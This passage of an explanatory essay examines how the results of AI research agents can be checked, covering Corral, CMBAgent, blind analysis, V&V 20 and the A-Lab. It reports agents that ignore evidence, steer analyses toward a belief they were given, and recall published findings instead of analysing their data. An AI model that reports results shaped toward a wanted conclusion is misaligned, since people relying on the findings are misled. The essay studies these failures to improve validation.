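Runs on the other research problems also went wrong without a warning. Five runs estimated the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. The largest estimate was about 800 times the smallest, and none agreed with the published value. On a problem about the sizes of planets, runs placed the boundary between Neptune-like and Jupiter-like planets anywhere from 118 to 203 Earth masses. On a problem about galaxies that bend light, only one run of five finished. It implemented its model correctly, but its main result differed from the published one by about four times the published uncertainty.

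These failure rates depend on the language model as well as on CMBAgent. The developers' evaluation, *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (2025), used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for its CAMB agent. On three advanced problems, that agent did much better than language models working without it, which failed systematically. A stronger model may well avoid the scaling mistake. It still could not extract a Hubble constant from data that do not contain one, although it might report the difficulty.

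### How agents used the evidence they gathered

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues judged results, as Rawat and Flek did, and also examined the steps that led to them. They built Corral, a set of test environments in eight scientific domains, and ran agents in it more than 25,000 times. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each with two ways of connecting the model to its tools.

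Some Corral tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. In others, the agent has to discover something hidden, such as which ions are in a solution or how the resistors in a closed network are wired. The best set-ups came close to full marks on guided simulation tasks, but no set-up reached 60% on the broadest versions of identifying ions or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

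The researchers then labelled the steps in a sample of runs with categories such as hypothesis, evidence, test and change of belief. The table shows the share of runs with each pattern.

| Pattern | Share of sampled runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
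| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the models being tested. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, but that check covered only 25 runs.

Agents can leave evidence unused and still reach the right answer. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, at 82%, and agents did best on those. An agent that follows a sound procedure may ignore an intermediate result without harm. In tasks where the agent had to find something hidden, the rate was lower, at 60%, but an ignored result could be the one that rules out the agent's answer.

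Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. Just one or two steps helped with procedural tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties. On tasks involving ions and molecular structures, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Without help, they had a less than 5% chance of succeeding at these tasks in all of four to six attempts. Even an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

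The choice of language model affected the results far more than the way the model was connected to its tools. The comparison covered only two ways of connecting them, and the newest model dated from September 2025, so later systems may behave differently. Corral also tests reasoning more than agreement with nature. For example, its ion solutions are simulated from thermodynamic data, and an agent passes by matching the simulation.

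### Execution faults, wrong assumptions and unsupported inferences

The two studies describe faults that need different remedies. The table adds the damp powder from the melting-point example.

| Fault | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution fault | CMBAgent leaves out the scaling setting | Inspect the code, or compare the output with a known answer |
| Wrong assumption | The specification treats damp powder as dry | Make a measurement that does not rely on the assumption |
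| Unsupported inference | CMBAgent reports a Hubble constant from supernova brightness alone | Ask which other values would fit the data equally well |

A programmer can repair the execution fault by adding the missing setting, but the chemist has to dry the powder and melt it again. Neither remedy would help with the Hubble constant, because the supernova data and the code may both be sound. The agent has to get another kind of data or withdraw the claim.

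An unsupported inference can also happen to be true. The middle of the range from 50 to 90 is 70, which is close to published values of the Hubble constant. A reviewer who only compared the agent's estimate with the literature might accept it, even though the observations contributed nothing to it.

### Why the data may not reveal the error

Engineers recognised that validation is harder than verification long before agents ran scientific workflows. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argued that people can verify code and its solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. Several features of physical research explain why validation is harder.

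A simulation shares its assumptions with the prediction it is supposed to test. Suppose an agent simulates argon to find its melting point. In the simplest common model of argon, the melting temperature is proportional to the strength of the attraction between atoms. Real argon melts at about 84 K, so if the agent uses an attraction 5% too strong in an otherwise accurate model, the simulation will give about 88 K. Rerunning it with a smaller time step, more atoms or a second program will still give about 88 K if the attraction is unchanged. A measurement of real argon would expose the error.

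The same limit applies to the scores for CMBAgent. The reference curves also came from CAMB, so a perfect score shows that the agent used CAMB properly, but not that CAMB's physics describes the universe.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend testing autonomous workflows on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, before running them on real instruments. But if the agent's prediction and the digital twin rely on the same model of the chemistry, their agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

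Different physical states can also produce the same data. The supernova problem is an exact example. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with larger numbers for fainter objects. A supernova's observed magnitude m depends on its true brightness M and its distance d:

m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

For a given redshift, which is the stretching of the supernova's light, the distance is proportional to 1 divided by the Hubble constant. Raising the constant from 70 to 77 therefore brings every supernova closer and lowers m by 5 log₁₀(1.1), or 0.21. If supernovae are really 0.21 magnitudes fainter than the agent assumed, the two changes cancel:

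| Hubble constant | True brightness M | Predicted observations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −19.30 | The same at every redshift |
| 77 | −19.09 | The same at every redshift |

Observing a thousand more supernovae would not separate these possibilities. An independent distance to a few of them would, because it fixes M.

The dark matter around NGC 3198 presents a similar difficulty, since a heavy, spread-out halo can produce much the same rotation speeds as a lighter, more compact one. In chemistry, silver and lead ions both form a white solid with chloride, so an agent that sees the solid and reports silver has not ruled out lead. Ammonia distinguishes them because it dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride. Corral's hardest ion tasks include ions with overlapping reactions for this reason. Ambiguous X-ray patterns are also central to the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that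 reported dozens of new materials.

Instruments add assumptions of their own, because most of them do not measure the reported quantity directly. Suppose the chemist replaces the thermometer with an infrared sensor. The sensor detects the heat radiated by the powder, and a program converts it to a temperature using

radiated power per unit area = emissivity × constant × (absolute temperature)⁴

The emissivity measures how well a surface radiates. Suppose the program assumes 0.95 but this powder has an emissivity of 0.85. When the powder melts at 134 °C, or 407 K, the program will report

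407 × (0.85 / 0.95)^(1/4) = 396 K, or 123 °C

if we ignore heat reflected from the surroundings. The sensor works, the program applies its formula correctly, and the result is 11 °C too low. Calibrating the sensor on a surface with an emissivity of 0.95 would not reveal the error, because the assumption is true for that surface.

The largest scientific facilities also produce too much data to store, so software selects which signals to keep, sometimes within microseconds. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that nobody can re-examine the signals it discards. If the selection rests on a wrong assumption about the signal, the evidence against that assumption may be gone before anyone analyses the results. They therefore want the record to include what the software removed and why.

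### Why more experiments are hard to get

When the data are ambiguous, the obvious remedy is another experiment. Software tests can be repeated thousands of times, but many physical tests are too slow for that. Testing whether a battery survives 1,000 two-hour charging cycles takes 83 days. Simulating faster ageing saves time but brings back the problem of shared assumptions.

Other tests destroy what they measure. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of a large batch of airbags would fail. Testers have to fire 299 airbags and see every one inflate, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%, and none of those airbags can then be sold. A chemist with only a few milligrams of a new compound has the same problem, especially if the compound decomposes when it melts.

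Corral's environments imitate these limits. The ion tasks supply a limited volume of solution, and one of the spectroscopic measurements is expensive. An agent with enough solution for one more test should choose the test that best distinguishes between the remaining possibilities. If it repeats a test whose result it can predict, it uses up the sample and learns little.

Conditions can change during a series of experiments too. Suppose an agent tests a reaction at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 °C, in that order, one temperature a day. Temperature has no effect on the yield, but the catalyst ages, which lowers the yield by one percentage point a day. The agent records 80%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 76%, and concludes that heat reduces the yield. If it repeats the series in the same order with fresh catalyst, it will get the same five numbers and draw the same wrong conclusion.

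This is another common-cause error. Repeating the 60 °C test on Friday would expose it by giving 76% instead of 80%. Testing the temperatures in random order also helps, because ageing then no longer increases with temperature. Checking that the robot carried out each step correctly would not lead to either precaution.

Finally, agreement under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. The usual formula for the period of a pendulum assumes a small swing. The real period is only 0.2% longer than the formula predicts when the pendulum swings 10° to each side, but 18% longer when it swings 90°. A laboratory could test the formula a hundred times at small angles without detecting the error at 90°.

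The relevant condition is easy to see with a pendulum, but with a new material the agent may not know which condition matters. A model tested on dry samples may fail in humid air even if the temperature, pressure and composition all stay within the tested range.

### What software can settle in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check some results without any experiment. Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions, axioms and earlier results. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say such machine checking is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation.

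On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, many with proofs in Lean. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

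A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Lean would have rejected the faulty step in a faithful translation of the argument, but it can only check what someone has translated.

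By OpenAI's count, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He is concerned about the larger share that nobody has checked in Lean.

Checking a result can be fast when a formal proof is possible. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The check took less than a day, compared with 83 days for the battery.

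A proof can pass a formal check even if the statement it proves is not the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about every number greater than 1, but the code also requires the number to be less than 1. No such number exists, so the proof checker Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. More generally, an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended meaning, according to a paper quoted in a Lean community discussion archive (2026).

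The written proof may also differ from the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's proof step by step. At one point the written version takes out the fourth power of a function, while the Lean version takes out the second. The written version then relies on an earlier publication that the Lean version does not use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of this mismatch, still thinks the code probably solves the problem. The Lean check is therefore good evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't certify the written argument.

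Even a correct and faithful proof only shows how the equations behave, which may differ from how a real fluid behaves. OpenAI's result is that the Navier–Stokes equations can predict an infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in nature, according to Scientific American. If the proof is right, it identifies a case where the equations stop describing a real fluid.

Physics also offers the opposite case, in which physicists rely on a theory without a proof that it is mathematically sound. Mathematicians have long sought such a proof for Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces between particles. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists see little relevance in the question because the theory's predictions already match measurements.

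### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Part of the argument is that a prediction that matches the data does not prove the model true, because a false model can make the same prediction. People often reason as if it did, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In the melting-point example, a skipped correction and a damp powder together produced the right answer of 134 °C.

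They also argue that natural systems are never closed. A Lean proof is closed in the sense that all its assumptions are in the code. But a groundwater model depends on the permeability of all the rock, and boreholes sample only a few places. An unknown fracture between two boreholes could change the flow, and checking the code would not reveal it.

Third, Oreskes and colleagues argue that model results are never unique, just as different physical states fit the same observations in the supernova and dark matter examples. They conclude that agreement with data confirms a model only partially, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

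Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that authors disagreed about validation. Some considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that data can only show a model to be invalid. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Engineers usually reply, as Roache did, that they claim only that a model is accurate enough for a stated use and range.

TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a university textbook chapter, explains that a model represents only the part of a system that interests its users, with the accuracy their question requires. A model can therefore be adequate for one question but not another, so a reviewer has to ask whether it is adequate for the question at hand. Suppose two models of a galaxy's dark matter halo have different masses but fit the galaxy's measured rotation equally well. Either can be used to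 predict the speed of a star between two measured positions, but the fit is not enough to establish the total mass.

The engineers' reply seems right for most laboratory work, where someone can measure the system under the conditions of use. The argument from Oreskes and colleagues is stronger when nobody can. Suppose an agent predicts that carbon dioxide will stay in a rock formation for 1,000 years, and the simulation matches the operators' ten years of monitoring data. The match supports the model for those ten years. Relying on the model for 1,000 years requires assuming that the same processes will continue and that no new ones, such as the slow corrosion of an old well, will begin. An agent should report that assumption with the prediction, because the monitoring data cannot test it.

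### When people can rely on a simulation without a new measurement

Engineers and scientists often act on calculations without testing each case, and much of this practice would be unjustified if a new measurement were always necessary. This is a reason to doubt the view of Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who describe simulation as a poor substitute for an experiment and hold that only measurement can settle whether a result matches reality.

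Consider a horizontal steel beam, fixed at one end, with a load at the other. An engineer calculates how far the free end will sink from

deflection = F L³ / (3 E I)

where F is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of steel and I describes the shape of the cross-section. For a 2 m beam with a load of 1,000 newtons, E of 200 billion pascals and I of 8 × 10⁻⁷ m⁴, the answer is about 17 mm. Few engineers would build the beam and measure it first.

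They can rely on the formula because laboratories have tested the stiffness of steel and the bending of beams many times, and the new beam resembles the tested ones in every respect that matters. The evidence also has a known limit. With five times the load, the formula gives 83 mm, but ordinary structural steel would start to bend permanently and the real beam would sink further.

Weather forecasters rely on simulations of a system that is far from closed, but they can check their previous forecasts against new observations every day. They use the long record of these comparisons to judge how much to trust tomorrow's forecast, though the record is less useful for weather unlike anything in it.

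In both fields, measurements made before the particular case arose had shown how far people could trust the simulation. The roadmap's claim is therefore too strong if it requires a new measurement for every result, but it holds if earlier measurements count, provided they cover the relevant conditions and nobody used them to tune the model.

Agents that search for new materials or molecules often fail to meet this condition, because a discovery is by definition something that nobody has measured. Searching also causes problems inside the tested range. Suppose an agent uses a simulation to estimate the strength of 1,000 candidate materials and picks the one with the highest estimate. Every candidate's true strength is 100, and the simulation's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10.

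The highest of the 1,000 estimates would be about 132 on average. The agent would report a material 32% stronger than the rest, although all of them are equally strong. The simulation has no systematic error and the agent compared the numbers correctly, but the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest positive error. Rerunning the same calculation would return the same 132. The laboratory has to measure the chosen material, even if it can trust the simulation for a candidate picked at random.

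## Stating the claim and comparing it with a measurement

Measuring the material an agent has chosen helps only if someone has decided what result would count as agreement with the claim. A laboratory that decides this after seeing the measurement can usually find a reason to accept the result, so it should write the claim down before the run.

Suppose an agent is looking for a solid electrolyte, a solid that conducts lithium ions inside a battery. It uses a simulation to predict the conductivity of each candidate in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). The laboratory could write:

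| Item | Entry before the run |
|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | Conductivity due to lithium ions |
| Conditions | 25 °C; a dry, dense pellet of stated composition |
| Intended use | Choosing materials for a battery that needs at least 5 mS/cm |
| Acceptable error | 2.5 mS/cm |
| Rival explanations | Electrons carry some of the current; moisture raises the reading; cracks lower it |
| Observation against the claim | A measured value more than 2.5 mS/cm from the prediction, after allowing for uncertainty |

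The acceptable error depends on the intended use. If a battery needs a conductivity of 5 mS/cm and the laboratory selects only materials predicted to have at least 7.5 mS/cm, a material whose prediction is 2.5 mS/cm too high still meets the requirement. The laboratory should also test each rival explanation. For example, to check whether electrons carry some of the current, it can attach electrodes that block ions, so that any steady current must come from electrons.

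*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also uses solid electrolytes as its example. It argues that an unexpected conductivity measurement should make an agent reconsider how the ions move, but that current systems dismiss it as noise. The paper calls for a central registry of all AI-generated hypotheses. An entry like the one above would let a reviewer see that an agent had dismissed a measurement, though it would not stop the agent from doing so.

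The entry should also describe the agent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives a template for studies of agents, and most of it also suits agents that do the research. Under it, researchers fix the model version, its settings and the exact prompts, disclose any pilot runs, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. An agent may still explore, but anything it finds that way is a new claim that needs its own test.

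The plan should change one thing at a time. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if an agent changes the method, the dataset and a setting together, it can observe a difference but cannot tell which change caused it.

### Why agents make a written claim more necessary

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Analyses of the same data are not fully independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but it still rises with every attempt. An agent can try a hundred analyses in minutes, while a person might try a handful in a week.

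Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data from a US health survey, including vitamin D levels and a depression score from 0 to 27. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and the other for evidence of no association. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each produced the evidence it was asked for. The table shows both results in the same unit.

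| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no association | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and its interval contains the first estimate, so it did not rule out the association. If the researchers had stated beforehand that only a change of at least 0.5 points would matter, both agents would have had to report finding no effect of that size.

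The prompts also determined much of the outcome. They told the first agent to apply the survey's weights and adjust for income, education and body mass, and the second to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment therefore shows how easily a user can steer an agent to a chosen conclusion, but not how often an agent drifts towards one without such instructions.

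In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief, for example about the effects of immigration, and asked it to analyse the data rigorously. They did not tell the agents to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On all four questions in the study, agents given opposing beliefs reported results that differed in line with those beliefs.

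In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. It appeared even in scrambled data with no real effect of immigration. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, so reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. Each run cost about $1.68.

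*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) specified in advance which quantity to estimate in nearly 5,000 runs, but the AI agents still disagreed, sometimes even about the direction of an effect. The written claim should therefore specify the analysis too, including which samples count and which corrections apply.

The two studies differ on how much an agent's belief alone affects its results. In the runs by Bertran and colleagues, telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect compared with telling it to look for support. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models and pick one, which may have given beliefs more opportunity to affect the results.

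If nobody fixed the analysis beforehand, a reviewer can still ask how unusual the reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this. Agents generate many acceptable analyses of the same data, and the reviewer counts how many gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction:

m = 2 × (analyses at least as extreme) / (all acceptable analyses)

If 20 of 1,000 analyses gave a value at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Among analyses by human research teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random. The m-value cannot detect an error that every analysis shares, such as one caused by a faulty thermometer.

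Fa and Culjak want every claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, since an agent can produce refutations as easily as support. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and limits the rate of false positives. However, POPPER only works on existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that new experiments are needed to separate the remaining explanations. Measuring the electrolyte with ion-blocking electrodes is such an experiment, because the claim and its rival predict different currents. They would treat the agent's output as a hypothesis until someone has run such an experiment.

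### Blind analysis in particle physics

Particle physicists faced the same problem with human analysts, and responded by hiding the answer until the analysis was complete. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains why this is necessary. Analysts must choose which events to keep, and several choices may be equally good but give slightly different results. Analysts who can see those results may favour the expected one, and may stop looking for mistakes once the number looks right.

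Roodman's evidence includes measurements of the lifetimes of B mesons, a type of short-lived particle. The measurements agreed with each other more closely than their stated uncertainties would suggest, and there was only a 1.5% chance of agreement that close. This does not show that any particular measurement was biased.

When searching for rare events, physicists hide the region of the data where the signal should appear. They choose their selection rules and estimate the background from simulations and the surrounding data before looking at the hidden region. If they chose the rules while looking at it, they could discard whatever did not resemble the signal. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) compares choosing rules this way to carving a statue by chipping away everything that doesn't look like the subject.

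For a precise measurement, physicists can hide the value itself. In the KTeV experiment, the software displayed

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × fitted value + C

and kept both the sign and the constant C secret. Suppose a laboratory did this with the electrolyte. If the fitted conductivity is 10.8, the sign is −1 and C is 25.3, the screen shows 14.5. Removing a noisy reading changes this to 14.7. The analysts can see that the choice matters by 0.2, but they cannot tell whether it brought the result closer to the prediction.

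*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires a collaboration doing a blind analysis to agree, before the real data go in, to accept the result and not change any step afterwards. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception for absurd results, such as a dark matter search whose candidates all appeared at midnight on the first weekend of every month. It also recounts that the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that had claimed to find free quarks, and that the group published no further results on them.

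Blinding slows an analysis, and it is difficult when nobody knows where a signal might appear. Roodman warns that such open-ended searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. One remedy is to develop the analysis on part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. The analysis is fully blind only if the final result excludes the data used for development.

An agent needs stricter separation from the data than a physicist does, because it can recalculate the hidden value with a few lines of code if it can read the raw measurements. The laboratory should store those measurements where the agent can't access them, have the agent submit a finished analysis, and run that analysis once on a separate system.

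### Keep calibration data apart from validation data

According to *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014), physicists use "tuning on the data" to mean optimising an analysis on the same data that will supply the result. Calibration deliberately tunes a model on data, so the same data cannot also validate the model.

Suppose the simulation predicts a conductivity of 4.0 mS/cm for a well-studied electrolyte at 25 °C, and the measured value is 5.0 mS/cm. The agent corrects the simulation by multiplying all its outputs by 1.25.

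| Temperature | Original simulation | After calibration | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 °C | 8.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | −3.0 |

The simulation matches the measurement at 25 °C exactly because the agent calibrated the model to that value. The measurement at 60 °C, which the agent did not use for calibration, shows that the simulation underestimates how quickly conductivity rises with temperature. If the agent adjusts the model to fit the 60 °C value as well, the laboratory will need a third measurement for validation.

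Validation data can also lose their value when an agent uses them only to choose between models. Suppose a laboratory knows which of ten materials conduct well enough, and an agent tests 200 models that guess independently at random. Any one model has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine materials right, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 200 will. On ten new materials, the winning model would get about five right. Bertran and colleagues note that repeated use of the same data can cause this problem even when every step looks sound.

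Splitting the data into calibration and validation sets will not reveal an error that both sets share. The conductivity of a pellet is its thickness divided by the product of its resistance and area. If someone records the thickness as 5% too large, every conductivity reading from that pellet will be 5% too high. A model calibrated on half the readings will match the other half and still be wrong. The laboratory should reserve all the readings from some pellets for validation, preferably pellets from a different batch.

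Another weakness of published measurements is that the language model may have seen them in training. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing the data they were given. Using a new or unpublished measurement avoids this problem.

### The V&V 20 comparison

Once the laboratory has fixed the claim and set aside the validation data, it can compare the prediction with a measurement. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard for this, V&V 20. It covers simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, but its arithmetic works for any prediction that is a single number.

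Let S be the simulated value and D the measured value. The simulation may differ from the truth because of model error, numerical error or wrong inputs, and the measurement has an error of its own. Subtracting one from the other gives

E = S − D = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The laboratory knows E but none of the errors on the right. It can, however, estimate the uncertainty u of the last three. If these errors are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

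u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then lies between E − 2u_val and E + 2u_val with roughly 95% confidence, provided the errors are approximately normally distributed.

Suppose the simulation of the new electrolyte gives 12.0 mS/cm and the measurement gives 10.8. The numerical uncertainty is 0.2, which the laboratory found by repeating the simulation with finer settings, much like grid refinement. The input uncertainty is 0.5. It comes from the lithium content, which the laboratory knows to within 2%, and each 1% changes the prediction by 0.25. The measurement uncertainty is 0.4. This gives

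E = 12.0 − 10.8 = 1.2

u_val = √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = √0.45 = 0.67

Twice the validation uncertainty is 1.34, which is more than 1.2, so the laboratory has not established that the model has any error. It also has not shown that the model is right, because the error could be anywhere from −0.14 to 2.54.

Now suppose a better instrument cuts the measurement uncertainty to 0.1. In practice it would probably also return a slightly different value, but keeping D at 10.8 shows the effect of precision alone:

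u_val = √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = √0.30 = 0.55

Twice the unrounded value is 1.10, so the same difference of 1.2 now shows a model error, somewhere between 0.10 and 2.30. The model has not changed; it looked acceptable before because the poorer measurement could not reveal its error.

A poor simulation can hide an error in the same way. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) compares a simulated jet with an experiment. For one measure of how quickly the jet spreads, the two differed by only 0.71 times the validation uncertainty. The study calls this result ambiguous because the simulation had too few samples, which made its numerical uncertainty large.

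The formula also shows that even with a perfect measurement of the electrolyte, twice the validation uncertainty would fall only from 1.10 to 1.08. The lithium content is now by far the largest source of uncertainty, so the laboratory should measure that next.

The simple formula fails when the simulation and the measurement share a source of error, according to the instructions for a workshop on simulated fluid flow, the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008). Suppose both values depend on the same estimate of the material's density, and an error in that estimate raises both by 0.4. The error cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, but the formula counts it twice, which makes the validation uncertainty too large. If the error raised one value and lowered the other, the formula would make the uncertainty too small.

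### Decide whether the error is acceptable

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the comparison estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail test. The user decides whether an error of that size is acceptable. The laboratory made that decision before the run, when it wrote down 2.5 mS/cm.

| Measurement uncertainty | Likely range of the model error | Model error established? | Shown to be within 2.5? |
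|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −2.94 to 5.34 | No | No |
| 0.4 | −0.14 to 2.54 | No | No |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 2.30 | Yes | Yes |

The most precise measurement reveals a model error and shows that the error is small enough for the intended use. A laboratory that accepted a model whenever E was smaller than twice the validation uncertainty would accept the model in the first two rows and reject it in the third, so it could pass almost any model by measuring imprecisely. It is better to accept the model only if the whole range falls within the acceptable error.

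If the range is partly inside and partly outside, the laboratory does not know the answer yet and has to improve the measurement or the inputs.

### State the range in which the result holds

The laboratory has measured this electrolyte's conductivity, so it no longer needs the simulation for that value. The model error matters because the laboratory wants to use the simulation on materials and at temperatures it has not measured. The comparison directly supports only the claim that the simulation probably overestimates the conductivity by 0.1 to 2.3 mS/cm at 25 °C for dry, dense pellets of this composition.

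More measurements extend that range. Engineers call the region spanned by the tested conditions the validation domain. According to *validation domain*, an entry by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, analysts who run the model at an untested point in this domain assume that its error there resembles the error at neighbouring tested points. This assumption can fail. If the electrolyte changes its crystal structure at 45 °C, tests at 25 °C and 60 °C may be a poor guide to the simulation's error at 40 °C.

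Listing each condition separately can also overstate the range of conditions tested. Suppose the laboratory tests a low-lithium material at 25 °C and 60 °C, but a high-lithium material only at 25 °C. If the report gives the range as "25 to 60 °C, low to high lithium", readers may think the model also works for the high-lithium material at 60 °C, which nobody tested. A table of the tested combinations prevents this.

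The laboratory should also test some materials the agent rejected. If it measures only those the agent selected, it cannot find out whether the simulation gives good materials low scores.

*Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) cites ASME's principle that validation applies to a particular model for a particular use. The electrolyte simulation meets an error limit of 2.5 mS/cm, but the same evidence would not be enough for a project that could tolerate an error of only 1 mS/cm. If the agent switches simulation methods, the laboratory has to repeat the comparison.

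Some claims involve a whole curve, such as conductivity at ten temperatures. Judging each point separately would raise the risk of a false alarm, just as trying many analyses does. ASME (2026) lists a companion standard, VVUQ 20.1, that combines several comparisons into one assessment and allows for errors those comparisons share.

### Claims with a yes-or-no answer

The claim "this compound formed" has no simulated value to subtract from a measured one, but the laboratory still has to decide beforehand which observations would confirm the claim. Physicists do this when they claim a discovery. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* advises defining the test, and the results that would count as significant, without knowledge of the relevant data.

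Suppose a robot attempts to make a new compound, and an instrument scores from 0 to 100 how well the product's signal matches the predicted one. Before the first attempt, the laboratory could decide that a score of 80 or more means the robot made the compound, a score below 60 means it didn't, and anything in between is undetermined. Without the middle category, an agent has to give a definite answer even when the evidence is weak.

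The laboratory then needs to know how often the test is wrong, so it should try it on samples whose contents it already knows. The samples without the compound should include the substances most likely to be mistaken for it, such as unreacted ingredients and compounds with a similar structure, because an empty sample holder would be too easy a test. By the same calculation as for the airbags, if the test gives no false positives on 29 such samples, the laboratory can be 95% confident that false positives occur less than 10% of the time.

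Even a good test can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose the test detects the compound in 90% of the samples that contain it and gives a false positive in 10% of those that do not.

| Attempts that really succeed, of 100 | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

An agent that attempts unusual compounds is more likely to be in the second row. Its laboratory needs a test with fewer false positives, or a second method to confirm each positive.

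A yes-or-no claim is often easier to test if it is restated as a quantity. For example, "the compound formed" could be true of a trace, so the claim could instead be "the compound makes up at least half of the product by mass". If the laboratory then measures 55% with a 95% uncertainty of 10 percentage points either way, the true share could be as low as 45%, so the claim is still undecided.

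## The A-Lab case: what the robots made and what the diffraction data could show

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had to decide whether each target compound had formed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Within months, critics argued that none of them was new. Szymanski and colleagues corrected the paper in January 2026. It now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer claims that they are new to science.

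### How the A-Lab made and judged a compound

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with calculated stabilities. The researchers chose compounds the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known structures.

For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. A neural network identified the compounds in the product, and another program checked the identification and estimated the amount of each compound. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the failed attempts to choose new starting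 powders. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target.

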